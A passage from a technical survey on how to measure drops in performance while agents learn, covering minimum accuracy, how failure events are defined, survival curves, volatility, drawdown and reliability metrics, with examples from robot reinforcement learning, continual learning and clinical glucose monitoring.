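Much of that improvement is possible without the new mechanism, since plain gradient descent without momentum already had an average minimum of 95.9%. Momentum keeps the parameters moving in the direction of recent updates, so they can overshoot when the task changes. The new mechanism helped more on Split-CIFAR10, where it had a minimum of 79.5%, against 68.7% for plain gradient descent and 52.8% with momentum. On Domain CIFAR-100, where the model sorts pictures into 20 broad categories and each new task brings new kinds of object within them, the minima of all four methods were within about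 four points of each other. These minima are not comparable with those of De Lange and colleagues, because Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues follow only the first task and average its low points over the later task switches.

Another simple remedy is to change only the classifier's last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. Łapacz and colleagues replaced this layer with a rule that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's own. On 100 image classes split into five tasks, this reduced the normalised gap from 54% to 24% and raised final accuracy from 25.5% to 35.2%. They used three seeds and tested only once per pass through the training data, so they could have missed shorter drops. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports a much smaller temporary drop when the new task is phased in gradually.

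A method can also achieve a small gap by learning less. When Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues removed the bursts of gain, or made them vanish immediately, performance on the first task stayed stable but the model learned the new tasks less well. A model with frozen parameters would have no gap. Minimum accuracy therefore needs to be reported with accuracy on the newest task. Worst-case accuracy includes the newest task, but with 20 tasks gives it a weight of only 5%.

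### Where a minimum misleads

Average minimum accuracy can hide a severe failure on a single task. If 18 old tasks each have a minimum of 0.90 and one falls to 0, the average minimum is still about 0.85. A developer whose product depends on that one task should look at the lowest minimum of any task. The average minimum can also be lower than the model's average accuracy ever was at any one time, because different tasks may reach their low points at different times.

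Averaging over task switches can mislead in the same way. With Adam, another common optimiser, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues' model lost 88% of its accuracy on the first two digits when the next two arrived. At the three later switches it lost 17%, 5% and 3%. The average loss is 28%, far below the first loss and well above the other three.

Tasks learned earlier also have more time to be forgotten. In a sequence of 20 tasks, the model switches tasks 19 times after learning the first, but only once after learning the nineteenth. Adding evaluations can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, so a long run tends to have a lower minimum than a short one even if both are equally stable. A fair comparison requires testing over periods of the same length, at the same intervals.

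The nadir does not measure how long accuracy stays low. An agent whose accuracy falls to 0.50 for a single step has the same nadir as one that stays at 0.50 for half the run. In a robot fleet, that difference in duration could mean thousands of dropped glasses instead of one.

Minimum accuracy also can't show what kind of loss occurred. In an experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining restored nearly all of it, so most of the knowledge was still in the parameters. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy at a single moment can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. Someone who relies on the model during the drop gets wrong answers in both cases, but the distinction matters to the developer, who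 may be able to repair hidden knowledge quickly.

### A true dip or a noisy reading

Measured accuracy varies by chance, so the lowest of many measurements is likely to understate an agent's true accuracy. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding in every episode. If we test it 1,000 times with 15 episodes each, there is a 90% chance that at least one test shows a success rate of 60% or lower. A plot of these tests would appear to show a serious failure even though the agent never got worse.

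Noise biases a minimum downward, which makes agents look more dangerous than they are. It biases a best checkpoint's score upward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found in published results. The bias of a minimum grows with the number of tests and the noise in each one. Windowed forgetting has both biases, because it subtracts an unlucky low from a lucky high. When De Lange and colleagues cut the Split-MNIST test set from all the images to 100 per task, the average minimum fell from 72.3% to 69.4%, which is within the spread between seeds, and windowed forgetting over 100 evaluations rose from 20.8 to 27.8.

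Larger tests give more precise readings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, gives a margin of about 16 points either way for a test with 36 questions and 4.4 points for one with 500. These margins apply to a single reading that the tester picked in advance. The lowest of 100 independent readings needs a wider margin. With 500 questions per reading and a true score of 50%, a reading must fall about 7.4 points below the true score before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, if we accept a 5% risk of any false alarm in the series.

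The surest check is to save every checkpoint and retest the one with the suspiciously low score on new episodes. If the low score was bad luck, it will mostly disappear. The retest isn't biased towards low values, because the new episodes weren't used to choose the checkpoint. On average, the original minimum is at or below the lowest true accuracy among the tested checkpoints, and the retest score is at or above it, since the chosen checkpoint may not have been the worst. Together, the two scores give a rough range for that lowest accuracy. *Memory or a Clock?* replays all 21 saved checkpoints of each run three more times, with fixed parameters and new random draws, to measure the noise along the whole curve.

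A tester can also reuse the same starting situations at every evaluation. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) did this with simulated walkers that learned to copy an expert. Each checkpoint was scored from the same 20 starting positions in a simulator without randomness, so any change in score had to come from a change in the parameters. The scores still swung widely, even from one training step to the next, while the error in copying the expert's actions fell smoothly. A low score from 20 fixed starts may be peculiar to those starts, so the checkpoint is still worth retesting from others.

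These swings mean that a tester can't dismiss a low reading just because the readings before and after it are high, since even a brief dip can be real. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried 1,000 alternative next updates on each of 600 policies produced by three reinforcement learning algorithms. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return (the total reward in an episode) to less than half its most common value. The simulated walkers that failed moved almost exactly like the successful ones until they suddenly took a wrong step.

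Block and colleagues found that averaging the parameters over recent training steps removed most of the swings in their walkers. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, had mixed results with a penalty that steers training away from actions whose predicted returns have extreme tails. The penalty reduced the standard deviation of the return after a single update from 799 to 196 for one simulated walker, but raised it from 265 to 413 for another simulated robot.

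## Counting failures: thresholds, duration and exposure

Measuring how often and for how long performance falls too low requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, learner B has two threshold crossings, at evaluations 4 and 8, and is below the threshold in two of its ten evaluations. Learner A never falls below it. A failure event is a threshold crossing that also meets stated rules on duration and on when the event ends. If an event requires two consecutive evaluations below the threshold, learner B has no events, because it returns to 0.90 or higher at the next evaluation after each fall.

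Since the same ten numbers can contain two failures or none, a tester should settle the rules before seeing the results.

### The rules that define an event

The limit can be absolute or relative. An absolute limit makes sense when somebody knows how much failure is acceptable, as the owner of a packing line might. It works less well across tasks of different difficulty. If an agent starts a hard task at 0.40, its performance can't fall below a limit of 0.70 because it is already below that limit.

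A relative limit, such as half of the starting performance, fits every task, but a success rate could fall from 0.90 to 0.46 without being counted as an event. Any error in the starting score also carries over into the limit. If an agent succeeded in 12 of 30 episodes at the start, the limit is 0.20. But its true starting success rate could plausibly be from 0.25 to 0.58, so the correct limit could be from 0.12 to 0.29.

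Requiring a failure to last for a minimum duration reduces false counts from noise. Suppose an agent's true performance stays exactly at the limit and every reading has an independent random error. Half the readings will be low, and a quarter of neighbouring pairs will go from above the limit to below it, so a hundred evaluations would produce about 25 crossings with no change in the agent. If an agent is well above the limit and each reading has a 5% chance of being low by error, two given readings in a row will both be low only 0.25% of the time. However, the requirement also excludes real failures that end before the next test, such as most stability gaps.

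An event could end at the first reading above the limit, or only after performance has stayed above it for some time. The longer the required recovery, the more falls merge into one event. If recovery must last four evaluations, learner B's two falls become a single event because only three good readings separate them. That event is still open when the run ends. Setting a higher level for recovery than for failure also merges falls. An agent whose readings alternate between 0.69 and 0.71 keeps crossing a limit of 0.70, but has only one event if recovery requires 0.80.

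Exposure is the amount of training or use over which failures are counted. Two failures in ten hours are much worse than two in a year. Exposure can be measured in steps, hours, queries or episodes, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning often count violations per episode.

An agent that has already failed can't begin a new event until it recovers, so the time it spends below the limit should not count as exposure. Suppose two agents each run for 1,000 steps. The first falls below the limit after 100 steps and never recovers, while the second falls below it five times for ten steps each. The first agent has fewer events, but it has one event per 100 steps spent above the limit, compared with about half an event (5/9.5) for the second.

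### How clinicians count low-glucose events

Doctors who treat diabetes have had to make the same choices. Too much insulin can push a patient's blood glucose dangerously low, and many patients wear a sensor under the skin that takes a reading every one to five minutes. Battelino, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous glucose monitoring and metrics for clinical trials*, set out an international consensus on counting these episodes:

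- **Limit:** 70 mg/dL for any low-glucose event, and 54 mg/dL for a clinically significant one. Both are absolute.
- **Minimum duration:** 15 consecutive minutes below the limit. An event longer than 120 minutes counts as extended.
- **End:** 15 consecutive minutes at or above the limit. A shorter recovery does not end the event, so this rule also merges close events.
- **Exposure:** at least 14 consecutive days, with at least 70% of the possible readings. People with frequent lows or unusually variable glucose may need longer.

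The sensors' readings differ from a reference measurement by 8–14% on average, and pressure on a sensor can make it read low for a while. Separate readings also can't show what happened between them. *Glycemic Variability and Fluctuations in Cognitive Status in Adults* therefore counts an event only if there are two low readings at least 15 minutes apart, with no reading above the limit in between.

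Other studies end the event differently. *Continuous glucose monitoring demonstrates low risk of clinically significant hypoglycemia* starts an event below 54 mg/dL but ends it only after 15 minutes at 70 or more. Suppose a patient's glucose is 50 for 20 minutes, 60 for 20 minutes, 50 for 20 more, and then 90. Under the consensus rule for clinically significant events, this patient had two events, because 15 minutes at 54 or above ends an event. With recovery set at 70, the patient had one. A study of heart rhythms during low glucose, *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes*, requires at least 20 minutes below its limit but ends the event at the first reading above it.

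These details change the results of real studies. In *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2*, Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues (2025) applied several rules to the same data, about a million hours of readings from 599 people who wore a sensor for ten weeks. Shortening the minimum duration from 20 minutes to 15 raised the event rate at the lower limit by 27%, from 1.08 to 1.37 events per person per week, and at the higher limit by 17–19%. Moving the higher limit by 0.1 mmol/L, about 2 mg/dL, made no statistically significant difference. If two studies used different minimum durations, a reader who compared their event rates could easily conclude that one group of patients was safer, even though neither study had made a mistake.

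The share of time below the limit counts drops of any length, so it avoids this problem. The consensus target for most patients is to spend less than 4% of the day (about an hour) below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

Koutroukas and colleagues also cite a rule that Russell and Beck proposed for trials of the artificial pancreas, a device that adjusts insulin automatically. Under this rule, a low-glucose event ends when glucose has spent 15 minutes at or above the limit and has risen at least 10 mg/dL above the event's lowest value. The rule depends only on the patient's glucose, so a tester could also use it to judge an insulin controller trained on data.

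### Seven robot tasks under four definitions

The number of failures in an agent's training run also depends on how failure is defined. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) trained SmolVLA, the compact robot model that Cowling also used, on seven simulated tasks at once. They wanted to know whether further reinforcement learning would destroy skills the model already had.

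The model turns random noise into an action in ten small steps. Adding fresh noise at each step makes the actions more varied, which lets the agent explore. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu compared three ways to set the amount:

- fixed noise, always 0.25
- learned noise, which a small network sets and which is trained along with the policy
- a controller that chooses among four levels from 0.12 to 0.42, with the least noise in familiar situations where the predicted reward is good and the most in unfamiliar ones where it is poor

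Each method had three seeds, and each run lasted 200 iterations. Every 20 iterations, the researchers tested the current checkpoint on 30 episodes of each task. A task counted as collapsed when its success rate was below half of its starting value. They fixed four versions of this rule in advance:

- **pooled:** the average over the last five tests, or 150 episodes, is below the limit
- **last scan:** the final test of 30 episodes is below the limit
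- **sustained:** two consecutive tests at any point in the run are below the limit
- **ever:** any test in the run is below the limit

The table gives the number of collapsed tasks out of seven.

| Noise | Seed | Pooled | Last scan | Sustained | Ever | First crossing (iteration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1337 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Fixed | 2337 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| Fixed | 3337 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 80 |
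| Learned | 1337 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Learned | 2337 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Learned | 3337 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Controller | 1337 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Controller | 2337 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Controller | 3337 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 160 |

With fixed noise and seed 1337, four of the seven tasks counted as collapsed under the pooled definition, and all seven did based on the last scan alone. The pooled average includes results from as far back as iteration 120, so three tasks that ended below the limit still averaged above it. The last-scan count is more relevant to someone about to release the last checkpoint.

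The definition also changes how the methods compare. Over all three seeds, fixed noise lost 5 of 21 tasks and learned noise lost 15 under the pooled definition. Under the last-scan definition, they lost 11 and 16. The controller lost at most one task under any definition, so its advantage does not depend on this choice.

The controller lost one task, and only narrowly. The task started at 0.400, so its limit was 0.200, and it scored 0.167 at iteration 160, 0.333 at 180 and 0.167 at 200. It counts as collapsed by the last scan and by the "ever" rule, but not by the sustained rule, because the two low tests weren't consecutive. A score of 0.167 is 5 successes in 30. One more success in each low test would have put the task exactly at its limit, and it would not have counted as collapsed under any definition.

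A task in the fixed-noise run with seed 3337 shows the opposite pattern. Its limit was 0.300, and it scored 0.267, 0.233 and 0.233 at iterations 80, 100 and 120, then recovered. Neither the last scan nor the pooled average detected this sustained collapse, because only one of the three low tests was among the last five.

Noise affects the "ever" rule more than the pooled definition. Suppose a task's limit is 0.20 and its true success rate stays at 0.25 throughout. One test of 30 episodes has a 20% chance of falling below the limit by bad luck. Over ten tests, there is about a 90% chance that at least one falls below the limit and the task counts as collapsed under the "ever" rule. The pooled average of 150 episodes has only about a 6% chance of falling below the limit. However, the pooled definition can miss a failure that was real but temporary.

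The controller's average noise was about 0.24, close to the fixed 0.25, so it did not protect the tasks simply by exploring less. Lowering the fixed noise to 0.15 did not protect them reliably, since one seed lost no tasks and another lost two by the pooled definition. However, three seeds per method are too few for a significance test to reach the usual 5% level. Another controller run, on a different computer, lost one task by the pooled definition, and three tasks crossed the limit at some point. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu keep this run separate because the two computers gave different scores even for the same starting model.

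The numerical format also mattered. The main runs stored parameters in a low-precision format that rounded away many small updates. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu repeated one controller run and one fixed-noise run with a more precise copy of the parameters, which preserved more of each update. Under the pooled definition, the controller lost three tasks and fixed noise lost all seven, but under the "ever" rule both lost all seven.

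No method improved the model. It succeeded in 65% of episodes before this training, and the three main controller runs averaged 56–59% over their last five tests. This drop doesn't appear in the pooled count because no task's pooled success rate fell by more than half.

### Time to the first failure

Counting collapsed tasks at iteration 200 ignores when they collapsed. The nine main runs covered 63 combinations of task and seed. Success fell below the limit at some test in 31 of them. The other 32 had not crossed the limit by iteration 200, and might have done so at iteration 220 or never. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out would make failures look more common and earlier than they were, and recording them as failures at iteration 200 would also be wrong.

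A survival curve shows the share of tasks that have not yet crossed the limit at each moment. A task that crosses the limit still counts as having crossed even if it later recovers. Since every main run lasted until iteration 200, we can calculate the last point of each curve from the "ever" column. It is 20 of 21 tasks for the controller (95%), 8 of 21 for fixed noise (38%) and 4 of 21 for learned noise (19%).

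When observation ends at different times, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = product over failure times t_i ≤ t of (1 − d_i/n_i)

Here d_i is the number of failures at time t_i, and n_i is the number of runs still under observation and unfailed just before t_i. Suppose one of five runs fails at iteration 40, one stops at 60 because its computer breaks, one fails at 100, and two reach 200 without failing. The estimated chance of surviving to 200 is (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3) = 53%. Discarding the interrupted run would give 50%, and counting it as a survivor would give 60%. The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to a run's risk of failing. If developers stop runs that look likely to fail, the estimate will be too optimistic.

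The times in the robot study are approximate because the researchers tested only every 20 iterations, so a first crossing recorded at iteration 20 could have happened at any point up to then. The 63 combinations are also not independent, because the seven tasks in a run share one set of parameters and a single bad update can worsen performance on all of them.

The length of a run can greatly change how safe a method looks. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching over several rounds. They compared their own system, M-ASK, which divides the work among several roles, with Search-r1, an existing method in which one agent does everything. They ran training ten times for each system and counted a run as collapsed if its score dropped to nearly zero and did not recover.

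| Training steps | Search-r1 runs collapsed | M-ASK runs collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 500 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A developer who stopped after 200 steps would have thought that Search-r1 usually trains without trouble. Dividing by exposure would not have corrected this. If the risk per step had stayed the same as in the first 200 steps, about 23% of runs would have collapsed by step 500 and 41% by step 1,000. The actual figures were 70% and 90%. The risk rose after step 200, and six of the nine runs that were still healthy then collapsed in the next 300 steps. With only ten runs, the exact risks are uncertain, but a single failure rate per step would describe these runs poorly.

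Exposure also affects whether a run counts as never recovering. In a 1,000-step run, a drop to zero at step 300 leaves 700 steps to recover, whereas a drop at step 990 leaves ten. A tester can avoid this difference by giving every run the same time to recover, for example 200 steps, and treating a drop as undecided if fewer steps remain.

### When a recovery doesn't last

An agent that climbs back above the limit may not stay there. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) studied small language models whose weights were restricted to three values to save memory. The models learned invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They scored each model by the number of bits it had learned per parameter, and counted it as collapsed if its score was below 0.20 in two consecutive tests after having been above 0.25.

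One experiment continued training models that had not yet collapsed, using nine constant learning rates (the setting that controls the size of each update) with two seeds each. In 13 of the 18 runs, the score fell below 0.20 after being above 0.25. Twelve of those 13 later climbed back above 0.25 at least once, but none ended there. If a single reading above 0.25 were enough to end an event, almost all of these runs would have counted as recovered at some point.

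Longer observation also revealed more collapses. At the most dangerous learning rates, all eight runs collapsed. Another eight runs used rates outside that range for 500 passes through the biographies. Four of them collapsed, the earliest at pass 360, so an experiment that ended at pass 250 would have missed all four.

Requiring two consecutive low readings can miss a collapse when a score swings widely. In a related experiment with a test every five passes, two runs finished at 0.117 and 0.126, far below the limit, but neither had met the rule because their scores kept jumping back up between low readings. A rule such as "low in at least six of the last ten tests" would be less sensitive to single good readings.

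The brief recoveries probably came from rounding rather than relearning. In one collapsing run, the model's largest output for a person's month of birth dropped from 6,937 to 27 between two tests, and its predictions for the month briefly returned to ordinary guessing. The underlying weights had hardly moved, but they now rounded to different values in the output layer, which the computer also stored at low precision. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar returned three collapsed models to a safe learning rate for 250 passes, their final scores averaged only 0.13–0.16, compared with about 0.34 before the collapse.

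The word "collapse" may overstate what these models lost. Nearly all of the fall in score came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. After the collapse, they predicted wrong months with very high confidence but predicted the other facts about as well as before. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the fall is lost knowledge. A well-defined event can still be misleading if the score behind it gives great weight to one kind of error.

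### Count, time and depth

Once the rules are settled, a tester can summarise the failures by their number, by the time below the limit, or by combining depth with duration. The last of these adds up the shortfall over time:

shortfall = sum over time of max(0, L − p_t) × Δt

Here L is the limit, p_t is the performance at time t, and Δt is the time between evaluations. The shortfall has the same form as the strong violation of a safety constraint, with low performance in place of high cost. For learner B, with a limit of 0.70 and evaluations one time unit apart, the shortfall is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19.

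If performance is a success rate and the agent makes attempts at a steady pace, the shortfall in hours times the attempts per hour is the number of extra failures expected, compared with an agent exactly at the limit during the same hours. At 100 attempts an hour, a shortfall of 1.0 hour means 100 extra expected failures.

In the table, three invented agents have a limit of 0.70 and never fall below it except as stated.

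| Agent's failures | Events | Hours below the limit | Shortfall (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate hours at 0.60 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Ten hours in a row at 0.60 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Two hours in a row at 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The number of events is the most useful figure if every failure has a fixed cost, such as sending a technician to restart a robot. It does not distinguish an agent that works badly for ten hours from one that nearly stops working for two. It also depends heavily on the rules for duration and recovery. An agent that fails once and never recovers has a count of one.

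Time below the limit is less sensitive to those rules, and it accounts for long failures. But it doesn't distinguish ten short failures from one long one of the same total duration, and it counts an hour at 0.69 as much as an hour at zero. Koutroukas and colleagues point out that many short episodes of low glucose may do more harm to patients' quality of life, while a single long one may be worse for the heart. They recommend reporting the rate of events with the time below range.

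The shortfall includes depth, but it is the same for all three agents in the table. One hour at 0.50 below the limit counts the same as five hours at 0.10 below, which is reasonable for spoiled boxes on a packing line. It is less reasonable for an insulin controller, because a patient can survive many hours of slightly low glucose but may not survive a short period of extremely low levels. Clinicians have tried to weight the depths by expert judgement instead. The Glycemia Risk Index, described by Battelino and colleagues, is based on 330 clinicians' assessments of patients' 14-day glucose records and gives extra weight to very low and very high values.

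None of these three measures counts a drop in performance that doesn't reach the limit, such as the fall in average success in Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's controller runs. A tester can add a second, higher limit, as clinicians do with 70 and 54 mg/dL, or measure changes in performance without any limit.

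## Volatility and drawdown

Volatility is the spread of the changes in performance from one evaluation to the next. Testers can calculate it without setting a performance limit, so it also reflects drops that would end above one. Learner B's nine changes are +0.02, +0.01, −0.38, +0.35, +0.03, +0.01, −0.28, +0.28 and −0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Learner A's changes all lie between 0 and +0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

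The spread of the scores would be a poor measure of instability, because learning also increases it. Suppose a learner climbs from 0 to 0.90 in nine equal steps. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, more than twice learner B's 0.14, although they never fell. Subtracting each score from the next, which statisticians call differencing, gives +0.10 every time, so the changes have no spread. *DTDD* (2026), a study of language models that learn from another model, reports the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy over the last five checkpoints, and notes that this gap includes any learning trend. By that measure, learner A has a range of 0.04 even though its scores never fell.

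The choice of statistic also affects whether a volatility measure captures large falls. Many researchers prefer the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. For learner B's changes, those percentiles are −0.04 and +0.03, so the range is only 0.07. Both falls and both recoveries lie outside these percentiles, so the range reflects learner B's ordinary daily variation but not the two falls that would worry its owner.

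Chance in the rollouts also adds to volatility. If an agent's true success rate stays at 90% and each evaluation uses 15 episodes, the change in measured success rate from one evaluation to the next will have a standard deviation of about 0.11.

### The fall from the best so far

Drawdown is the fall from the best performance so far to the present one:

D_t = max_{u ≤ t} p_u − p_t

Learner B's drawdown is 0.38 at evaluation 4 (0.93 − 0.55), 0.03 at evaluation 5, 0.28 at evaluation 8 and 0.04 at evaluation 10. It is zero at all other evaluations, so the maximum is 0.38. Learner A's drawdown is always zero.

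Volatility does not distinguish rises from falls. Suppose that over ten evaluations, one agent's score changes once, from 0.50 to 0.90, and another's changes once, from 0.90 to 0.50. The changes between consecutive scores have a standard deviation of 0.13 for both agents, but the maximum drawdown is 0 for the agent that improved and 0.40 for the one that got worse.

Volatility can also miss a slow decline completely. An agent that starts at 0.90 and loses 0.01 at each of the next 40 evaluations ends at 0.50. No single drop would alarm anyone, and the volatility is zero because all the drops are identical, but the drawdown reaches 0.40.

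Drawdown can exaggerate an agent's decline, because the best score so far may have been lucky. An agent with a constant 90% success rate has about a one in five chance of succeeding in all 15 episodes of an evaluation. Once it has done so, its measured drawdown averages 0.10 for the rest of the run.

### Three reliability metrics for training

Chan and colleagues built three of their reliability metrics from these two ideas. Each applies to a single run:

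- **Dispersion across time:** the interquartile range of the changes within a sliding window
- **Short-term risk:** the CVaR (the average of the worst stated fraction) of the changes
- **Long-term risk:** the CVaR of the drawdown

The source paper writes drawdown as a negative number, but this section writes it as a positive one. Averaging learner B's two worst values gives 0.33 for both short-term and long-term risk. The agent that slowly declined to 0.50 has a short-term risk of only 0.01, but its eight largest drawdowns average about 0.37.

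The width of the window can change the dispersion a lot. With windows of five changes, learner B's interquartile ranges are 0.02, 0.02, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.07, which average 0.14, twice the figure for the whole run. The range is only 0.02 in the first two windows, even though each contains the fall to 0.55 and the recovery. Chan and colleagues used windows of about 100 evaluations in their robot experiments. An agent could crash and recover more than twenty times in a window of that size without much effect on this metric.

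They used differencing instead of subtracting a fitted trend line because they judged their learning curves to be closer to a random walk, in which each shock shifts all later scores. The evidence for this is mixed. When they ran a standard test for random walks on the undifferenced Atari runs, it rejected a random walk in 72% of them. By their account of the test, a rejection means that the scores fluctuate around a trend. If those fluctuations are independent, differencing makes their spread about 41% larger.

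Algorithms that earn larger rewards also tend to vary more, so Chan and colleagues divide the training metrics by the range of performance, defined as the 95th percentile minus the starting performance. This suits agents trained from scratch. But learner B starts at 0.90 and its 95th percentile is 0.94, so its long-term risk of 0.33 becomes about 8. It would be 0.35 if the learner had started at zero and had the same falls. A developer who measures a deployed agent that keeps learning should probably divide by something else, such as the starting performance.

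Comparisons also depend on how often the tester evaluates. Chan and colleagues warn that this affects long-term risk, because sparse tests miss peaks and troughs. They hold that sparse testing only makes their other metrics noisier, as long as performance has no regular cycle, because those metrics divide each change by the time between evaluations. This division overcorrects when drops are brief. If we test learner B only at evaluations 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, we still see both crashes, as falls of 0.37 and 0.27, but dividing by the doubled interval gives a short-term risk of 0.16, half the original figure. The division also overcorrects for a random walk, whose changes grow only with the square root of the interval, so testing a quarter as often would roughly halve the short-term risk. It seems safest to compare any of these metrics only between runs with the same evaluation schedule.

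### What the original experiments found

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robots such as a walker, an ant and a humanoid. DDPG, TD3 (an improved DDPG) and SAC learn from stored experience. The other two were REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, and PPO, which limits how far one update can change the policy. The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times per robot, for two million steps per run. They also analysed published runs of four DQN variants on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game.

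On the robots, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, better than the other three algorithms. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every training metric. When Chan and colleagues froze the last checkpoint of each run and tested it on 30 rollouts, both algorithms ranked relatively poorly on reliability. On Atari, a version of Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics.

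These algorithms all date from 2018 or earlier, so the rankings are of little use for choosing one today. The rankings are also averages of ranks across tasks, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Chan and colleagues tuned the robot algorithms for final performance, and tuning for stability might have produced a different order. Each point on their robot curves averaged several recent training episodes, which would have made any short drop look smaller. The results still show that an algorithm can do well on average performance, on steadiness during training or on steadiness afterwards without doing well on the other two.

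### Later uses

Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) were among the first to use the metrics, in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*. They plotted TD3's runs without smoothing and found that a nearly optimal policy could become arbitrarily bad by the next evaluation. They scored each checkpoint on 100 episodes, so chance in the rollouts explains little of these drops. To address the problem, they kept the old policy until a new one beat it in a statistical test on ten episodes of each.

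The conservative method gave the lowest dispersion of the four methods compared. But a policy that can change only once every 10,000 steps will have low dispersion if the tester evaluates it every 1,000 steps, even if the replacements are bad, so short-term risk is more informative. On that measure, the conservative method beat ordinary TD3, but a cruder rule that kept whichever policy had scored highest did about as well.

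*A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) made the metrics part of a benchmark. On one task, an agent arranges the components of a computer chip. DDQN, a variant of DQN, ended with an average score of −1.13 and PPO with −0.99. DDQN's long-term risk was 1.20, forty times PPO's 0.03, while its short-term risk was only 0.07. DDQN must have scored far below its best for part of training, which the final scores barely show. The two risk figures can't show whether its score declined gradually or fell once and stayed low, because a single large fall has little effect on an average over many changes.

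Uchendu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to pace like a dog. During training, PPO's short-term and long-term risk were about half of SAC's. After training, SAC was steadier and did better in its worst rollouts. On the same benchmark's trotting task, PPO's finished policies varied less than SAC's. The pacing result also differs from that of Chan and colleagues, who had found SAC's finished policies relatively unreliable, so a reliability ranking from one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

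*Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) applies the metrics to algorithms that choose lockdowns and vaccination programmes in a simulated epidemic. Dispersion was higher for the algorithms that allowed for errors in infection counts and in people's compliance with the rules. The researchers attribute this to the uncertainty they modelled. An algorithm can therefore look less reliable because it was trained under more realistic conditions.

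Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to protect simulated computer networks, with 25 runs for each setting. They compared five rewards and also counted how many machines the attacker had actually compromised. The figures in the table are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines.

| Reward at each step | Dispersion across time (thousandths) | Machines compromised |
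|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.11 | 2.69 |
| −1 if every machine is compromised | 0.09 | 10.29 |
| Both of the above | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 2.33 | 6.29 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 2.45 | 6.21 |

Agents that lost a point only when the whole network was compromised had almost the lowest dispersion but by far the worst defence. An attacker could hold ten machines without affecting their reward. Total compromise was rare, so their reward stayed near zero throughout and their learning curves were flat.

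Bates and colleagues conclude that the three sparse rewards make training more reliable over time. But much of the large gap in dispersion may come from the scale of the rewards. Agents penalised for each machine typically scored between −500 and −1,000 per episode, while those penalised only for total compromise scored between 0 and about −3. The dispersion formula doesn't rescale the scores, so multiplying every reward by 100 would multiply the dispersion by 100 without changing what the agent does.

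### A harm or a warning sign

Volatility itself does some harm. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer with an unstable algorithm has to save and test checkpoints more often to catch a good one, and wastes computation on relearning. Volatility also makes the agent's quality depend more on when training stops. Two of learner B's ten checkpoints are below 0.70, so a developer who stopped at a random one and released it untested would have a 20% chance of releasing a bad agent.

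Volatility includes sudden improvements as well as drops in performance, but only the drops harm the people who rely on an agent while it learns. Short-term risk and drawdown therefore describe their losses better than volatility does, and shortfall below a limit is better still if someone knows what the limit should be.

Volatility could still be a useful warning that something worse is coming. This is plausible because Rahn and colleagues found policies for which up to a tenth of the possible next updates would have halved the return. The return of such a policy is likely to drop again, and past drops may be a sign that a policy is of this kind.

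Practitioners mostly recommend other warning signs. According to *What Broke & Why*, most failed training runs of language models show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. These include a sudden jump away from the original model's behaviour, outputs that the software can't parse, and a *shrinking* spread of rewards among attempts. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from, however high the average is. This spread is measured across attempts, not over time, but anyone who treats low variation as reassuring would misread it.

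Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a collapse of this kind. Language-model agents did household tasks in a text simulator and received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The training method, GRPO, compares attempts within a group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

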